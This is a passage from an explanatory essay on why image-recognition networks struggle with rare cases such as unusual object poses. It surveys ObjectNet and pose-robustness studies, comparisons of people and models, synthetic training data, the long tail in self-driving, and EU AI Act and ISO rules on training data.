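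Later models provide a better test. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives scores for a family of models from Meta, which learned from 5.4 billion pictures with captions, and for Google's SigLIP 2, which learned from 10 billion. None of these models trained on labelled ObjectNet examples for the test:

| Model | Parameters in image network | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes | iNaturalist (species) |
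|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, small | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 16.9% |
| SigLIP 2, medium | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% | 26.7% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% | 31.5% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% | 25.9% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% | 35.3% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 41.1% |

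The 40-point gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy has closed. The best models now score higher on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet than on ImageNet itself, although the ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes, so the two aren't directly comparable. Copies of the test pictures in the training data probably don't explain the improvement, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that removing close matches from CLIP's training data made almost no difference to its accuracy on objects in unusual positions.

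The prediction that the benefits would saturate has therefore done badly so far, and the prediction of diminishing returns has held up better. Perception Encoder's training set has about 4,500 times as many pictures as ImageNet's 1.2 million. If the whole rise from 29% to 88% came from the extra pictures, each tenfold increase would have added about 16 points, which is the kind of logarithmic growth that Udandarao and colleagues describe.

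But the extra pictures don't account for all of it. The three SigLIP 2 models learned from collections of the same size, and the large one scored 14 points higher than the small one on the shared classes. The large model also received pictures at a higher resolution, so the gap isn't purely an effect of network size. Much of the tail remains, as the last column shows. A model that recognises 88% of common household objects in odd positions identifies only 41% of the plants and animals in iNaturalist, which covers thousands of species.

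### Familiar objects in strange poses

ObjectNet's workers could only photograph objects in poses that they could hold or prop up. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used computer graphics to test other poses. It rendered 30 detailed 3D models of things found on roads, such as school buses and traffic lights, at random rotations and positions against a plain background. Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, recognised 83% of ordinary views of the objects but only about 3% of the random ones. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could make the network misclassify it.

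Most of these poses are rare on the road, so 97% is not an estimate of how often the network would fail there. But buses sometimes lie on their side after a crash, and Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of such scenes that the network misclassified.

*Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a much larger collection of 3D models, also reports that accuracy falls dramatically on randomly rotated objects. It compares accuracy on a random view with the chance of being right on at least one of 12 views. Being right at least once in 12 views would be easier even if pose made no difference, so the gap overstates the effect of rotation.

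Rotating the training photographs is easy, but a program that turns a picture of a chair upside down can't reveal the underside of the seat. Networks trained on rotated photographs do well when an object turns within the plane of the picture but still struggle when it turns in depth. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more were quite robust to unusual poses. It also says that collecting enough pictures of such poses to match these networks would be impractical.

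In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same test. Each picture showed one of 51 objects, either upright or rotated, and they had to choose between two names for it, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 0.04 seconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
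| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, misclassified them, and that put networks at a disadvantage. But even on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet classified correctly, the five image networks averaged only 80%, while people were almost perfect.

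People needed time to do this well. With a glimpse of 0.04 seconds, they made about as many mistakes as the networks, although on different pictures. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain goes over a difficult image repeatedly, while the image networks they tested process each picture in a single pass. If that is right, part of the remedy is to change the architecture. One of the five networks was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and still scored only 70.1%, so a large amount of data alone was not enough here.

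Gemini's result complicates this. Gemini may have trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or on the 3D models used in the test, which were available online, or it may make better use of the two names offered. Google published too little about it for outsiders to tell which explanation is right. All the models in the table are from 2024 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about the best current systems, but newer work suggests viewpoint is still a problem.

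*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well image networks mark out objects seen from new angles. SigLIP 2, which does very well on ObjectNet, got substantially worse at extreme angles, while CLIP and DINOv3 mostly held up better. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that vision-language models can detect that an object has turned but have trouble estimating by how much. Every candidate picture in this test shows the same object, so the test measures spatial reasoning, and a model could fail it and still name the object correctly.

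### Children, chicks and data efficiency

Another argument against blaming the data is based on people's performance on tests like these. If a child can learn to recognise objects robustly from far fewer pictures, the pictures must contain enough information, and the networks use it poorly.

For *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) showed distorted pictures to 146 children aged 4 to 15. Even the four- to six-year-olds outperformed networks trained on ImageNet. Some networks trained on far larger collections matched people, but the researchers estimated how many images a child takes in and concluded that the children had needed relatively little data. The children also relied mainly on shape, as adults do.

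An estimate like this depends on what counts as an image. A child sees objects turn, move and pass behind one another, and can pick them up, while a network trained on ImageNet gets a million unrelated still images. Evolution may also have given the child's brain useful structure that a network has to learn from its images. Children and networks therefore differ in both data and algorithm.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) removed much of this difference in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* They used newborn chicks, whose visual experience researchers can control from hatching. Each chick grew up in a chamber where the only object it could see was a virtual one on a screen, then had to recognise that object from new angles. The researchers simulated the chamber, recorded what an animal moving inside it would see, and trained networks on the recordings. The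 networks learned without labels, by treating images close together in time as similar.

The networks solved the same recognition task as the chicks. They were vision transformers, a common design with few built-in assumptions about pictures, so their success is evidence that such an algorithm need not use data inefficiently. Some of the apparent inefficiency of networks may come from training them on still photographs. However, recognising one object in an empty chamber is much simpler than telling a pedestrian from a bin in the rain.

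### Making the missing pictures

If cameras rarely capture a situation, engineers can try to simulate it. Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) did so for rare animals in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*. They added computer-generated pictures of a rare species to real camera-trap photographs and considerably reduced the errors on that species. More generated pictures helped, as did more variety in pose, lighting and animal models.

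Alcorn and colleagues had less success when they added rendered pictures of road objects in difficult poses to ImageNet and trained a network on the combined set. The network did not become much better at recognising other objects of the same class in unusual poses. The researchers had only 30 objects for 30 classes, so the added pictures showed one school bus from many angles rather than many school buses. They thought many more 3D models might help, but that improving how networks handle three dimensions might work better.

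Image generators can produce training pictures without 3D models, but they also do poorly on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues prompted three generators for pictures of the rarest concepts in their study. The generators often drew the wrong thing, and they failed to produce a recognisable ocarina, a small wind instrument. Newer generators may do better, but a generator trained on few pictures of ocarinas is unlikely to be a good source of more.

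Even when a generated picture is accurate, a real one may be more useful for training. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared generated pictures with relevant real ones retrieved from the generator's own training set. Training on the real pictures worked as well or better in every comparison. So it makes sense to search existing collections first and simulate only what they don't contain. But somebody has to think of a situation before simulating it, which is a problem for rare cases that nobody has foreseen.

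### The long tail of driving

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that unforeseen situations, or edge cases, are a basic weakness of deep learning. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he describes a Tesla that encountered a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person, who was partly hidden behind the sign, nor the sign, which was not in its usual place. Marcus thinks that deep-learning networks depend too heavily on resemblance to their training examples. In his view, more driving data would fix this failure but not those in countless other unforeseen situations, so the networks need to be combined with systems that reason explicitly.

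Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision work until 2022, is more optimistic about the method but not about the speed. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and he said each nine takes about the same amount of work. He thought his team had gained two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

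That rate is slow, but faster than collecting data by chance would allow. Each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the remaining failures ten times rarer, so finding the same number of examples by chance takes ten times as much driving. The work per nine can stay constant only if engineers also get better at finding failures. Tesla has tried to do this by having customers' cars send back recordings of particular situations, such as partly hidden stop signs.

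Waymo's driverless taxis are the best evidence that a company can handle enough rare cases to operate without a driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers on similar roads. The taxis had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. They drove only in selected cities, with detailed maps and remote staff to help, so the figure doesn't show that their recognition software would work everywhere.

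Even this record is short for measuring a death rate, because deaths are so rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning as the 3/n rule to the American death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Any large change to the software would weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

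Rare cases were still causing unexpected problems in 2026, when Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads. The recall fits Marcus's claim that new edge cases keep turning up, although recognition didn't fail there. It is weaker evidence for his stronger claim that the approach can't become reliable enough to use. A driver can be safer than average without handling every possible situation, and a driverless car can reduce the harm from an unfamiliar situation by stopping safely, as long as it notices that something is wrong.

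### What laws and standards require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems that learn from data. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for gaps and biases in the data and take account of the place and setting where people will use the system.

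The qualifications matter because no collection can include every rare case. Article 10 does not specify how many examples are needed, so a developer could comply with only a few pictures of a rare case if it justified that choice. The article focuses on the data, but another article of the Act requires the finished system to be accurate and robust.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some forms of biometric identification, and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't cover systems built solely for military use, and it leaves cars mainly to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

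Carmakers have their own standards, which are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera network misses a pedestrian in glare. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers are supposed to make the known hazardous situations safe and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

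ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers have to use the car's safety requirements to decide what the training and test data must contain, and keep checking the data as conditions change. The specification also covers model design and monitoring after sale, so a manufacturer can't meet it by collecting pictures alone. If a car can't learn to recognise a hazard reliably, the manufacturer can add another sensor or keep the car off roads where that hazard occurs.
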